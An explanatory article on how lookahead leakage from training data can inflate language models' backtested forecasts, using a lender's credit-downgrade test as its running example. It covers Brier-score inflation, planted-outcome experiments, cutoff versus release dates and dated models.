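# Checking that a pretrained model's predictions rely only on the inputs supplied

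## What the check has to establish

A backtest tests a predictor on past cases as if their outcomes were still unknown. Banks, investors and researchers use backtests because they would otherwise have to make forecasts today and wait months or years for the results. Large language models complicate backtesting because their training text may describe how the past cases ended, and some models can also search the web while they answer. Leakage is any route by which information about an outcome, unavailable on the date of the supposed forecast, reaches the prediction.

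Suppose a lender wants early warning of credit downgrades. It has 1,000 transcripts of old earnings calls, in which company executives present results and take analysts' questions. It sends each transcript to a model hosted on the provider's servers and asks for the probability that a rating agency cut the firm's credit rating within twelve months of the call. The lender cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. It already knows which firms were downgraded, so it can score the forecasts right away. If they look good, it wants to use the model on this quarter's calls.

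The lender is hypothetical, but researchers have tried much the same task. In *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024) had language models forecast rating changes from company filings, past ratings and financial data. The models did worse than an older machine-learning method built on decision trees. Drinkall and colleagues also warned that when developers keep training data secret, nobody can be certain how much of a language model's good performance comes from memorisation.

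### The parts of the test

Each transcript, together with its known result, is a record. The payload is everything the lender sends in one request: instructions, data fields, text and files. The model has to predict as if it were the as-of date, here the day of the earnings call, using nothing that anyone learned later.

A language model takes text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, its developer runs it over a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) counts the text from all of these stages as training data. The later stages matter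 because their text can be newer. For Llama 2, an older model from Meta, the pretraining text ended in September 2022 and the tuning data in July 2023.

The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current Claude models. If one of the lender's calls took place in October 2019, its twelve-month period ended more than five years before either date. The lender also cannot look up whether the training data include the downgrade. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data only as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and other sources.

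### Why a good score may not carry over

Articles written after an event go into the same training collection as articles written before it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give two examples using Llama-3.3-70B. They supplied a firm's name, its ticker and a date, but no news, and let the model answer "up", "down" or "unknown". For Kodak's share price on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The shares rose by as much as 318% that day. For Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, it gave "up" a probability of about 0.97, which was also correct. The Amazon answer might be partly a sensible guess, because the company's spending often grows, but it is hard to explain the Kodak answer that way.

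Here, a model "knows" an outcome if training on text about that outcome shaped its weights in a way that can affect its answers, even if it never states the outcome. Conventional statistical models rarely have this problem because they work from a fixed set of signals. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares language models to human traders instead. Nobody backtests a trader by asking what she would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote, because she cannot forget the result.

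Ludwig and colleagues state formally that the average error on a tester's sample reflects the error on new cases only if overlap between the sample and the training data does not make the model look more accurate than it is. They compare the resulting bias to that from an omitted variable in a regression, because membership in the training data affects the score but the tester cannot observe it. The model cannot have memorized outcomes for this quarter's earnings calls, so whatever part of the old score came from memory disappears.

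Their own experiment also shows how easily one can misread a score. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Answering "no" every time would have scored higher, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so these scores are weak evidence of memory. Better evidence is that GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions word for word when given the first half of each.

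Rating changes are just as lopsided. In the data that Drinkall and colleagues assembled, 93.4% of companies kept the same rating from one period to the next. The lender should therefore score probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 scores as follows:

(0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the agency cut the rating, and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it did not.

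The lender averages this score over all its records. If agencies downgraded one firm in ten, forecasting 0.1 for every firm would give an average of 0.09 with no insight into any of them, so the model has to score below 0.09 to be useful. It can appear to do this easily if it remembers some of the downgrades. If the transcript alone supports a forecast of 0.2 but a half-remembered downgrade pushes it to 0.9, the score on that record falls from 0.64 to 0.01. Inflation is how much leakage improves a measured score beyond what the model's legitimate information would allow.

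How large it is varies a good deal with the task:

- *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models from the same family whose training text ended in different years. In one family, the extra information in the latest model's signal carried a premium of 40.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in predicting stock returns from headlines.
- Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, damped the influence of memorised outcomes in five smaller models and measured the change in their backtest returns on five large stocks. For the most affected model the average correction was −67.1%.
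- Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, found that models which had read later text were better at retrieving relevant passages from earlier calls, but no better at forecasting returns. Forecasts of earnings surprises improved, though on calls that none of the models had read the gain might have been zero.

So the lender cannot presume that its score is badly inflated, and it has no standard discount to apply. Banking supervision does not provide a ready-made procedure either. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists back-testing as one way to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, but it excludes generative AI from its scope and leaves banks to choose suitable controls.

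### What the model may draw on

No pretrained model could rely only on the inputs supplied, if that condition is taken literally. To interpret a transcript, the model needs to know English, some accounting, and what a covenant is and why breaching one worries creditors. The inputs don't supply this knowledge, and without it there would be no reason to use a language model.

A workable check lets the model use a second source of information besides the supplied text. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, write the proper target as E[Y | X; I], the expected outcome Y given the supplied text X and a permitted information set I, which contains nothing from after the as-of date. If a model's predictions correlate with the part of the outcome that cannot be predicted from X and I, the model is using other information.

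For the lender's call of October 2019, this sorts the model's knowledge into three kinds:

- General knowledge available at the as-of date is allowed. That airlines have high fixed costs is an example, and so is anything the press had reported about the firm by then.
- Later knowledge about the world is not allowed. That a pandemic grounded most flights in the spring of 2020 is an example. Using such knowledge is evidence leakage, since it points towards the outcome without stating it.
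- The record's own outcome is not allowed. If the model learned in training that an agency downgraded this airline in 2020, that is a memorised outcome.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) count a factual claim as a leak if the earliest date on which the public could have known it or worked it out falls after the as-of date. Timeless truths, such as those of arithmetic, are never leaks. If a claim's date is vague, the rule uses the latest day it could mean, so "2023" counts as 31 December 2023.

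A model forecasting from October 2019 may assign some probability to a recession within the year, as an economist could have done then, but it may not treat the 2020 recession as settled. Treating it as settled improves the model's score, even though the recession doesn't reveal which firms the agencies will downgrade. Suppose agencies normally downgrade 5% of such firms in a year and downgraded 15% in this one. A forecast of 0.15 for every firm then gets an average Brier score of 0.1275, which is better than the 0.1375 from a forecast of 0.05 for every firm.

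Sarkar and Vafa found a model doing something close to this. They gave Llama 2 the opening remarks of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, told it to consider only information up to the call, and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% without the instruction. They also looked for indirect traces and found that 26.6% of answers mentioned "pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain", compared with 19.7% when they repeated the exercise for the previous year. They rightly interpret this with some caution.

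The two disease terms alone rose from 2.2% to 8.0%, which could account for most of the increase. A firm could reasonably have worried about its supply chain in 2019 anyway.

A firm's long-run reputation is harder to check because it seldom comes with a date. Suppose the model treats a manufacturer as a safe, conservative borrower. Any credit analyst in October 2019 might have thought the same from decades of filings and press coverage. But the model's assessment also reflects later years, up to its cutoff, in which the firm went on paying its debts. If a text from 2026 says "The company has never suffered a downgrade", it contains the answer the lender asked for. The rule of Zhang and colleagues allows only the dated version, that the company had never suffered a downgrade as of October 2019.

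The way texts are selected can bias what a model learns about a firm's reputation, even when every text predates the outcome being predicted. Sarkar and Vafa describe a news archive that covers only firms that survived to some later date. It omits small firms that failed, so a model trained on it will rate small firms in general too highly.

The rule works for claims that somebody can write down and date. For an impression that the model never puts into words, it is better to compare the model's probability with the one an otherwise identical model would have given if its training text had stopped at the as-of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) define leakage by this difference in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. The lender cannot build the second model, but it can use the comparison to decide what to count as leakage. The comparison also allows for recency, the legitimate background knowledge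 that varies with how close a case is to the training cutoff.

### Three claims of rising strength

A tester who has checked for leakage may want to claim any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model could not reach any outside source during the request. It covers whether the model could search, open files or call other tools, but not what the weights already hold or what the lender itself put in the payload. It is still worth establishing separately, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They gave three models 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models could not recall the answers from training. When the models had a search tool restricted to earlier dates, 16.7% to 18.5% of the reasoning behind their forecasts, weighted by its influence, relied on later information. Without search, the figure was at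 most 0.6%.

A stronger claim is that the tester found no sign of memory above a stated bound. Zhang and Stadie write of their own negative results that "a null bounds; it does not certify", and with each one they report the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected, which is 2.8 times the standard error. If the lender estimates inflation with a standard error of 0.01, that minimum is 0.028. If the model's whole advantage over a flat forecast is 0.02, a finding of "no significant inflation" is nearly worthless, because memory could account for all of the advantage without being detected.

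The strongest claim is that the model could not have had access to the answers. Establishing this depends on the choice of model and records, together with a closed set-up; questioning the model cannot establish it. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a model whose fixed weights were published before the test documents existed. They point out that closed hosted models can't be used this way, because their training data are undisclosed and the provider may keep adjusting them. Another case is forecasts archived before the outcome, which Zhang and Stadie treat as clean by construction. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the gold standard as forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers.

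The lender's transcripts and the rating decisions that followed them are old and public. With a current hosted model, the lender can hope to show that the model had no access to outside sources and to set an upper limit on how much its predictions relied on memory. To claim that the model could not have had information about those decisions, the lender would need different records.

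## How outcomes get into a model's weights

If the lender's own staff had typed up the transcripts from recordings and the transcripts had never been online, no copy could have entered a training collection. The model's weights might still encode which firms the agencies downgraded, because many other people wrote about the downgrades.

### The indirect route

Zhang and Stadie trace the problem to a common cause. Events after the as-of date decide the outcome and also prompt people to write about them. For example, an airline loses most of its passengers in the spring of 2020. A rating agency downgrades it, and journalists, analysts and the airline itself write about the same troubles. If a model is trained on that text, the training changes the weights that produce the forecast for the October 2019 call. This can happen even if the lender's transcript isn't in the training data. A model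 with a mid-2026 cutoff could have learned the information from more than six years of later text.

Ordinary next-token training is enough to make the connection, and results from Gao and colleagues fit this account. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B date-only questions, the average combined probability of "up" and "down" was clearly above zero for dates in the training period. It was almost zero for dates in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

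Checking the dates of the inputs doesn't help here. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, point out that a model can be trained on text from after the as-of date even when every word of the payload predates it. Their example is a 2007 article on housing. A model trained only on text up to then might label its tone optimistic, whereas one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might label it negative. So the lender would still have the problem if it asked for the tone of a transcript instead of a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if she knew what happened next. That knowledge wouldn't change the revenue figure she reported from the transcript, but it probably would change her list of the firm's main risks.

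Searching the training data for copies of the test records, a common check for contaminated benchmarks, would therefore miss most of this leakage even if the provider allowed the search.

A model trained on an article headed "Agency cuts airline to junk" can memorise that outcome, while many articles about parked aircraft and cancelled routes can give it only evidence of the outcome, which is called evidence leakage. A memorised outcome concerns one firm, so it can help the model distinguish an airline that was downgraded from one that was not. Evidence usually shifts the forecasts for a whole industry or period together. Evidence leakage is also harder to detect, because a model asked directly whether the agency downgraded the firm could answer "unknown" and still use the evidence in its forecast.

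### What a partial memory is worth

Even a weak trace of the outcome can improve the score a good deal. To work out how much, Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast part of the way towards what happened:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The honest forecast is the probability the model would have given from legitimate information alone. The outcome is 0 or 1, and w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete memory). The name "convex pull" comes from "convex combination", the mathematical term for this kind of weighted average.

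Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives the error:

forecast − outcome = (1 − w) × (honest forecast − outcome)

The Brier score is the square of this error. If b₀ stands for the honest forecast's Brier score, the leaked forecast scores (1 − w)² × b₀, and leakage has therefore saved

b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

Take an honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that happened, so that b₀ = (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. With w = 0.5 the forecast becomes 0.65 and the score falls to 0.1225. Half of the leaked signal has produced 75% of the gain from full memory. Other values of w give:

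| w | Forecast | Brier score | Saving | Share of the full saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 0.0931 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4900 | 100% |

The first steps reduce the loss most because squaring gives large errors more weight. Moving this forecast from 0.30 to 0.37 lowers the loss by 0.0931, while moving it from 0.93 to 1 would lower it by only 0.0049.

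The saving also depends on b₀, which is large when the outcome was a surprise. The lender's 1,000 records include 100 downgrades, and an honest forecast of 0.1 for every firm gives an average score of 0.09. If the model has half-memorized 20 of the downgrades (w = 0.5), each has a b₀ of 0.81 and saves 0.6075, so the average falls to about 0.078. If the model had instead perfectly memorized that 20 other firms kept their ratings, the average would have fallen by only 0.0002.

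In the first case, the model would clearly beat the flat forecast, but only because of 2% of the lender's records. If the lender checked a random sample of 50 records for memorized outcomes, it would miss all twenty more than a third of the time. This is why Zhang and Stadie consider an average leakage rate the wrong thing for an auditor to measure.

The value of w should depend partly on press coverage. Zhang and Stadie suggest treating it as a product of three factors: whether the model absorbed the fact at all, whether it uses the fact in this task, and how directly the fact gives the outcome. They don't claim that scores are enough to estimate each factor separately. But w is likely to be higher for a national airline whose downgrade made the front pages than for a parts supplier whose downgrade appeared in one agency notice. On this account, most of the inflation comes from surprising,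 well-covered cases.

The convex pull is an assumption, and it doesn't cover later information that misleads the model. Suppose the model has learned that agencies downgraded many airlines in 2020, so it raises its forecast of a downgrade for one airline from 0.1 to 0.6. If that airline kept its rating, the score on the record worsens from 0.01 to 0.36, even though the forecast used leaked information. Helpful and misleading leakage can cancel out, so a lender that finds no net inflation cannot conclude that the model used no later information.

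### Experiments with planted outcomes

Nobody can observe w or the honest forecast for a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie trained outcomes into a model themselves. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both copies were trained on the same filler text, about 95 million tokens, mixed with news-style documents about questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

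One copy, the treatment twin, got documents that stated how the questions had turned out. The control twin got the same documents without the outcomes. A separate model checked that it could answer each question from the treatment version but not from the control.

The experiment covered 988 questions that resolved before April 2026. Zhang and Stadie left out questions that the original model already answered correctly with high confidence. They randomly assigned each remaining question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. Afterwards, they subtracted the treatment twin's Brier score from the control twin's. Both twins trained on the same topics, so the difference should come from the stated outcomes rather than fresher background knowledge.

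With no documents the difference was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. It was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and always forecasting that rate would score around 0.14, so the differences with documents are substantial.

Even with 64 documents that stated the outcomes outright, the fitted w was only 0.42. Zhang and Stadie associate values near 1 with memorised outcomes and intermediate values with evidence leakage, but their own result suggests that a tester can't use w to tell the two apart, because a model may hold an outcome in its weights and use it only in part.

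To test the formula, they sorted the questions into five groups by the control twin's Brier score, estimated a single w from how far the treatment twin's probabilities had moved, and predicted the inflation in each group. At 64 documents, the measured inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The prediction fell inside the 95% confidence interval for three of the five groups at 64 documents and for four at 16 documents.

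The formula's largest error was on the hardest questions, where its prediction was too high. A w of 0.16 would fit that group, compared with roughly 0.5 for the three easiest groups. Apparently the model makes less use of a stated outcome when everything else it has learned points to the opposite outcome.

The steep rise across the groups is also somewhat doubtful, because Zhang and Stadie grouped the questions by the control twin's error and then used that same error as one side of the comparison. The hardest group could therefore show a gain partly by chance. To address this, they sorted the questions again, into thirds by how uncertain the market had been before the outcome. At 64 documents, the inflation was 0.068 in each of the two more certain thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain one, where the formula predicted 0.127.

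They consider this consistent with their conclusion, but the figures are flat. It follows almost from arithmetic alone that leakage improves predictions more on outcomes that turned out to be surprising. The experiment does not show that leakage improves predictions more on questions that looked uncertain beforehand.

As a side effect, the leaked text misled the treatment twin. Most planted outcomes were "no", so the twin's probabilities shifted towards "no" by 0.09 to 0.10 on all questions, including those for which it had seen no documents. More than a third of the 543 questions that resolved after the planted period ended in "yes", and the shift worsened the Brier score on the full set by 0.028.

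Adding weights to a finished model is not the same as pretraining. For evidence from pretraining, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed published results from Hubble, a suite of models that other researchers built to study memorisation. Those researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair saw ordinary web text, and the other saw the same text plus benchmark questions with their answers, inserted up to 256 times. For the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text, accuracy on the inserted questions rose as follows:

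| Copies inserted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The clean model's accuracy varied by as much as 5.1 points between the groups of questions, so the gains from one and four copies are uncertain. The gains from more copies are far too large for this variation to explain. Model size also mattered, as models with 1 billion parameters showed large effects only at high numbers of copies. But the Hubble researchers inserted the test questions themselves, and the questions have no dates, so their data show only how repetition strengthens memory. The evidence for the indirect route comes from the twins.

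### What models recall of economic data

The most detailed evidence for a commercial model comes from Lopez-Lira and colleagues. They asked a version of GPT-4o whose training data end in October 2023 for past economic figures, giving only the name of the series and the date. They set the model to return its most probable answer. In a separate test, they supplied about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date. They compared results for January 1990 to September 2023 with results for October 2023 to February 2025.

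| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of the headlines, share correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Exact date of the headlines, share correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

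The later period includes only 17 monthly figures for unemployment and inflation and six quarterly figures for GDP, but the S&P 500 result is based on 292 daily answers and shows the same break.

A model that can supply the unemployment rate for April 2020 contains good evidence about which year was bad for borrowers, even though none of these figures is itself a credit downgrade. A model that can date a page of headlines may well be able to work out the date of an undated earnings call too, and so connect the call with what happened afterwards.

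Recall of individual share prices was less consistent and followed press coverage. From 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3.16% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.24% for the smallest. GPT-4o got the direction of the monthly price change right 79.5% of the time for the largest firms, but only 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than chance. Recall was also better for recent years. For monthly changes in US payrolls, the average error was 66.3% over the whole period before the cutoff and 0.00% over its last nine years. A lender whose borrowers are mostly small firms may therefore face less risk from memorised outcomes, though the model's knowledge of the economy is still a risk.

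Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that such tests give only a lower bound, since a different prompt might bring out more. That is right in principle, but one of their illustrations is weak. When they supplied the two previous months' prices, the errors for individual shares shrank, which they read as context helping recall. But a model can get close to this month's price by repeating last month's, and errors also shrank after the cutoff, where there was nothing to recall. With the earlier prices supplied, accuracy on direction for the sampled companies was 72% to 76% after the cutoff, nearly the same as the 74% to 76% before it.

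Researchers also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 when estimating GDP growth. When this instruction was only in the system message, which is sent before the user's question, the average error for later quarters was just 0.05 points. When the user's message repeated it, the model gave no answer for 38 of 51 quarters, and the average error on the other 13 was 0.59 points. The weights were the same both times, so repeating the instruction cannot have removed the model's knowledge of later growth and only changed how the model used it.

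That version of GPT-4o is now more than two years old. The nearest thing to a repeat on newer models is *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. The models get only the question and four options. For each model, the benchmark estimates the month in which accuracy finishes falling from its earlier level to a lower one, and this month varies between models. Two of the models, Sol and Luna, were also significantly worse at recalling company earnings from after the decline than from before it. Newer models therefore still carry date-specific financial facts in their weights, although their multiple-choice accuracy can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's errors on exact figures.

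A model that can recall a figure when asked may not use it in a forecast. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such use by comparing ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in two settings. When prompts simulated a past date, the forecasts were about as accurate as established benchmarks. Forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale. Memory of the outcomes would produce this pattern, but the staleness suggests another cause as well, because a model forecasting past its cutoff also lacks recent legitimate information. To separate the two causes, a tester needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model known not to have been trained on outcomes from the same period.

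## Choosing records and models that cannot know the outcome

If the lender tests the model on records whose outcomes the model had no chance to learn, the lender doesn't have to work out how much the model remembers. It should therefore choose the records and the model before planning any other check, because later tests can fail to detect what the model remembers. However, such records are often scarce or slow to arrive, and some can be used only with weaker models.

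### Forecasts registered in advance

The lender could send this quarter's transcripts to the model now, store the probabilities and wait twelve months. No training data can contain a downgrade that hasn't happened. To convince others, the lender should first write down the list of firms, the prompt, the exact model and the scoring rule, then deposit them with the forecasts somewhere that records the date and prevents later changes. Otherwise it could try ten prompts and report only the one that happened to score best.

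Paleka and colleagues consider this approach impractical for evaluating new models quickly, and the wait is a problem for the lender too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the model may be retired from 1 September 2027. Forecasts made with it in December 2026 can't be checked until December 2027, so the lender might learn how well the model performed only after it can no longer use it.

One round of forecasts may not be enough either, because a year's outcomes all depend on the same economy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster in 2023 who saw the next US presidential election as a coin toss could assume one winner and base every forecast about 2025 on that. The results would look excellent half the time. Similarly, a model that is too pessimistic about every borrower will look skilful in a recession. Registering forecasts over several quarters reduces this risk but lengthens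 the wait.

### What a stated cutoff is worth

Using past records avoids waiting for new outcomes, provided the recorded outcomes are newer than the model's training data. The obvious method is to take outcomes from after the training cutoff, but as Paleka and colleagues explain, developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to support this kind of test. The published date may cover only pretraining, and user preferences collected later for post-training can add a little newer information. When Paleka and colleagues wrote, Mistral gave no explicit cutoff for its models.

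Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback, bug reports and text generated by other models among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This material could be newer than the web pages in the training data, as Llama 2's tuning data were.

Developers also use "cutoff" to mean either the date the training data end or the date through which the model's knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but January 2025 as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A tester who took January as the cutoff would treat six months of training data as unseen. Anthropic has also published comparison tables with a single column headed "Knowledge cutoff", so a tester should look for the date the training data end.

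Paleka and colleagues tried to show that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had knowledge from after October 2023, the cutoff OpenAI states for it. They asked the model when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, and it gave the correct date and place, 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The two governments had not announced the meeting until 8 November, after the stated cutoff.

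Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm that this is leakage. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. The example is also only one question, and in the larger tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o's recall of economic figures got much worse after October 2023, so any knowledge it has of later events is probably sparse. Still, one line in the system prompt changed the answer, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own knowledge.

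### The release date as a limit

A developer cannot train a model on events that happen after it has fixed the weights. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the release date as a strict upper bound on the training data, whatever cutoff the developer states. The bound applies only to the weights, since a system prompt can contain newer text.

The rule works only if each request reaches the same weights. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights behind a model ID. It may still change the surrounding software, such as request routing and safety filters, which can slightly alter the model's answers. Some older models have short aliases, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", that point to the most recent dated version, so the lender should use the full ID. The lender still has to rely on Anthropic's statement that the weights are fixed.

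Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and since 8 October it has sent requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Suppose the lender's test includes a downgrade from 20 August, after the release of 3.7 Flash. If the lender reruns the test in November with the same code, the forecast will come from 3.8 Flash, which was released after the downgrade. The lender should therefore record the date of every request and check it against the provider's change log.

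Models are now often released soon after their cutoffs. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a little over four months after its stated cutoff. The other dates below come from Anthropic's model pages, including *Models overview* and *Claude Fable 5*, and from Google's *Gemini models*.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Just over 4 months |
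| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | About 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 2025 | About 10 months |

Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a three-month buffer would allow the lender to use outcomes from May 2025 onwards, about six months earlier than the release date would. For Claude Fable 5.1, the same buffer would end after the model's release, at the end of September 2026, so the lender would gain nothing from it. A buffer also only makes memory of the outcome unlikely, whereas using the release date rules it out.

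The lender also has to decide whether to compare the model's release date with the date of the earnings call or the date of the outcome. Suppose a call took place in April 2026, a model came out in September, and an agency downgraded the firm in November. The record is clean in that the model cannot have memorised the downgrade, but its training data might include reports from May or June about the firm losing its largest customer, which would be evidence leakage. To exclude that as well, the lender needs calls held after the release.

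### Finding enough clean records

If the lender forecasts downgrades over twelve months, this requirement leaves it no finished records for Claude Fable 5.1. The first calls after the model's release took place in autumn 2026, and their outcomes will not be complete until autumn 2027. The lender could instead forecast downgrades over three months and have its first results in January 2027. But if agencies downgrade 10% of firms in a year, they downgrade only about 2.5% in a quarter, so the lender would need about four times as many calls to see the same number of downgrades.

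With an older model, the lender could use finished records now. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, and the model's ID carries the date 1 October 2025. Calls from November 2025 took place after both dates, and the twelve months following them are over. But providers can withdraw older models. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models in June 2026, and since September it has offered the 2.5 models only to people who had already used them. A good result for Claude Haiku 4.5 also would not show how well the newer model the lender wants to use would do.

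A small test may also fail to detect real skill. Suppose the lender has 200 clean records, and the model forecasts 0.3 for a fifth of the firms and 0.05 for the rest. Suppose also that these forecasts are exactly right on average, so agencies downgrade 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. The model's expected Brier score is 0.080, against 0.090 for a flat forecast of 0.1. The advantage of 0.010 is real, but its standard error with 200 records is about 0.006. For an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size at the 5% significance level, the advantage has to be 2.8 times its standard error. The lender would therefore need

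(2.8 × 0.0856 / 0.010)² ≈ 575 records,

where 0.0856 is the standard deviation of the saving per record. This assumes that the records are independent. Firms in the same economy are not, so the true requirement is higher. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about stock trading, where they consider the period after the cutoff too short for reliable conclusions.

If a lender short of records adds calls from early 2026 whose outcomes are already known, the selection itself can reveal those outcomes. By December 2026, an agency may already have downgraded a firm whose call was in March, but no firm can yet have gone the full twelve months without a downgrade. Every settled record from that month is therefore a downgrade, and a model that worked this out could correctly forecast 1 each time. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, and found it in at least 3.8% of the questions in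 one published forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. Their remedy is to use only questions whose answer the tester could already have confirmed, whatever it turned out to be.

The lender should also use the list of firms as it stood on the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. Someone who later writes test questions from news reports is unlikely to include that question, because the press stops covering a company that no longer exists.

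### Outcomes that nobody published

The lender's own files are another source of past outcomes. They show which private borrowers missed a payment in 2020. If nobody reported this, no model could have learned it directly, so the lender could test a current model on these old cases without waiting for new outcomes.

A lender testing a model on its past loans must first check that the outcomes stayed private. A missed payment may have led to a court case, a sale of the loan or a bankruptcy that the local press covered. The lender's staff could also have disclosed it, for example by discussing the loan with a chatbot and submitting the conversation as feedback. If the borrower's troubles were public, the model could have learned of them in training and inferred the missed payment, even though the payment record is private.

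Even when the outcomes are private, a pretrained model can still use what it learned in training about the economy, such as how restaurants fared in 2020. The test would also differ from the lender's task, because the model would predict missed payments by small private firms from loan files, whereas the lender wants to predict rating downgrades of listed firms from earnings calls.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

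If a developer trains a model only on text from before the as-of date, the lender can use records of any age. *DatedGPT* describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The developers trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, which they sorted by the date a crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it cannot contain anything from 2016.

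Post-training data was harder to keep free of later facts, because the usual instruction datasets contain answers written recently by people or models. For DatedGPT, one language model selected suitable documents from each year, and another turned them into questions and answers. The second model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script discarded any output that broke this rule, leaving about 60,000 question-answer pairs per year. Recent models still chose the documents and questions, but this procedure leaves little room for later facts.

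To check the result, the developers measured each model's perplexity on company headlines from every quarter. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The 2020 model's perplexity rose steadily on headlines from after 2020.

They then used 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 to measure what later knowledge adds. A model classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares, and the developers compared the answer with the next day's return. In the dated version of the test, the model from the previous year classified each headline. In the other version, the latest model classified all of them. They did the same for PIT, a family of dated models with 4 billion parameters from another group. The figures are basis points of return for a change of one standard deviation in the signal:

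| Family | Dated models | Latest model | Premium on the extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| PIT, before instruction tuning | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 |

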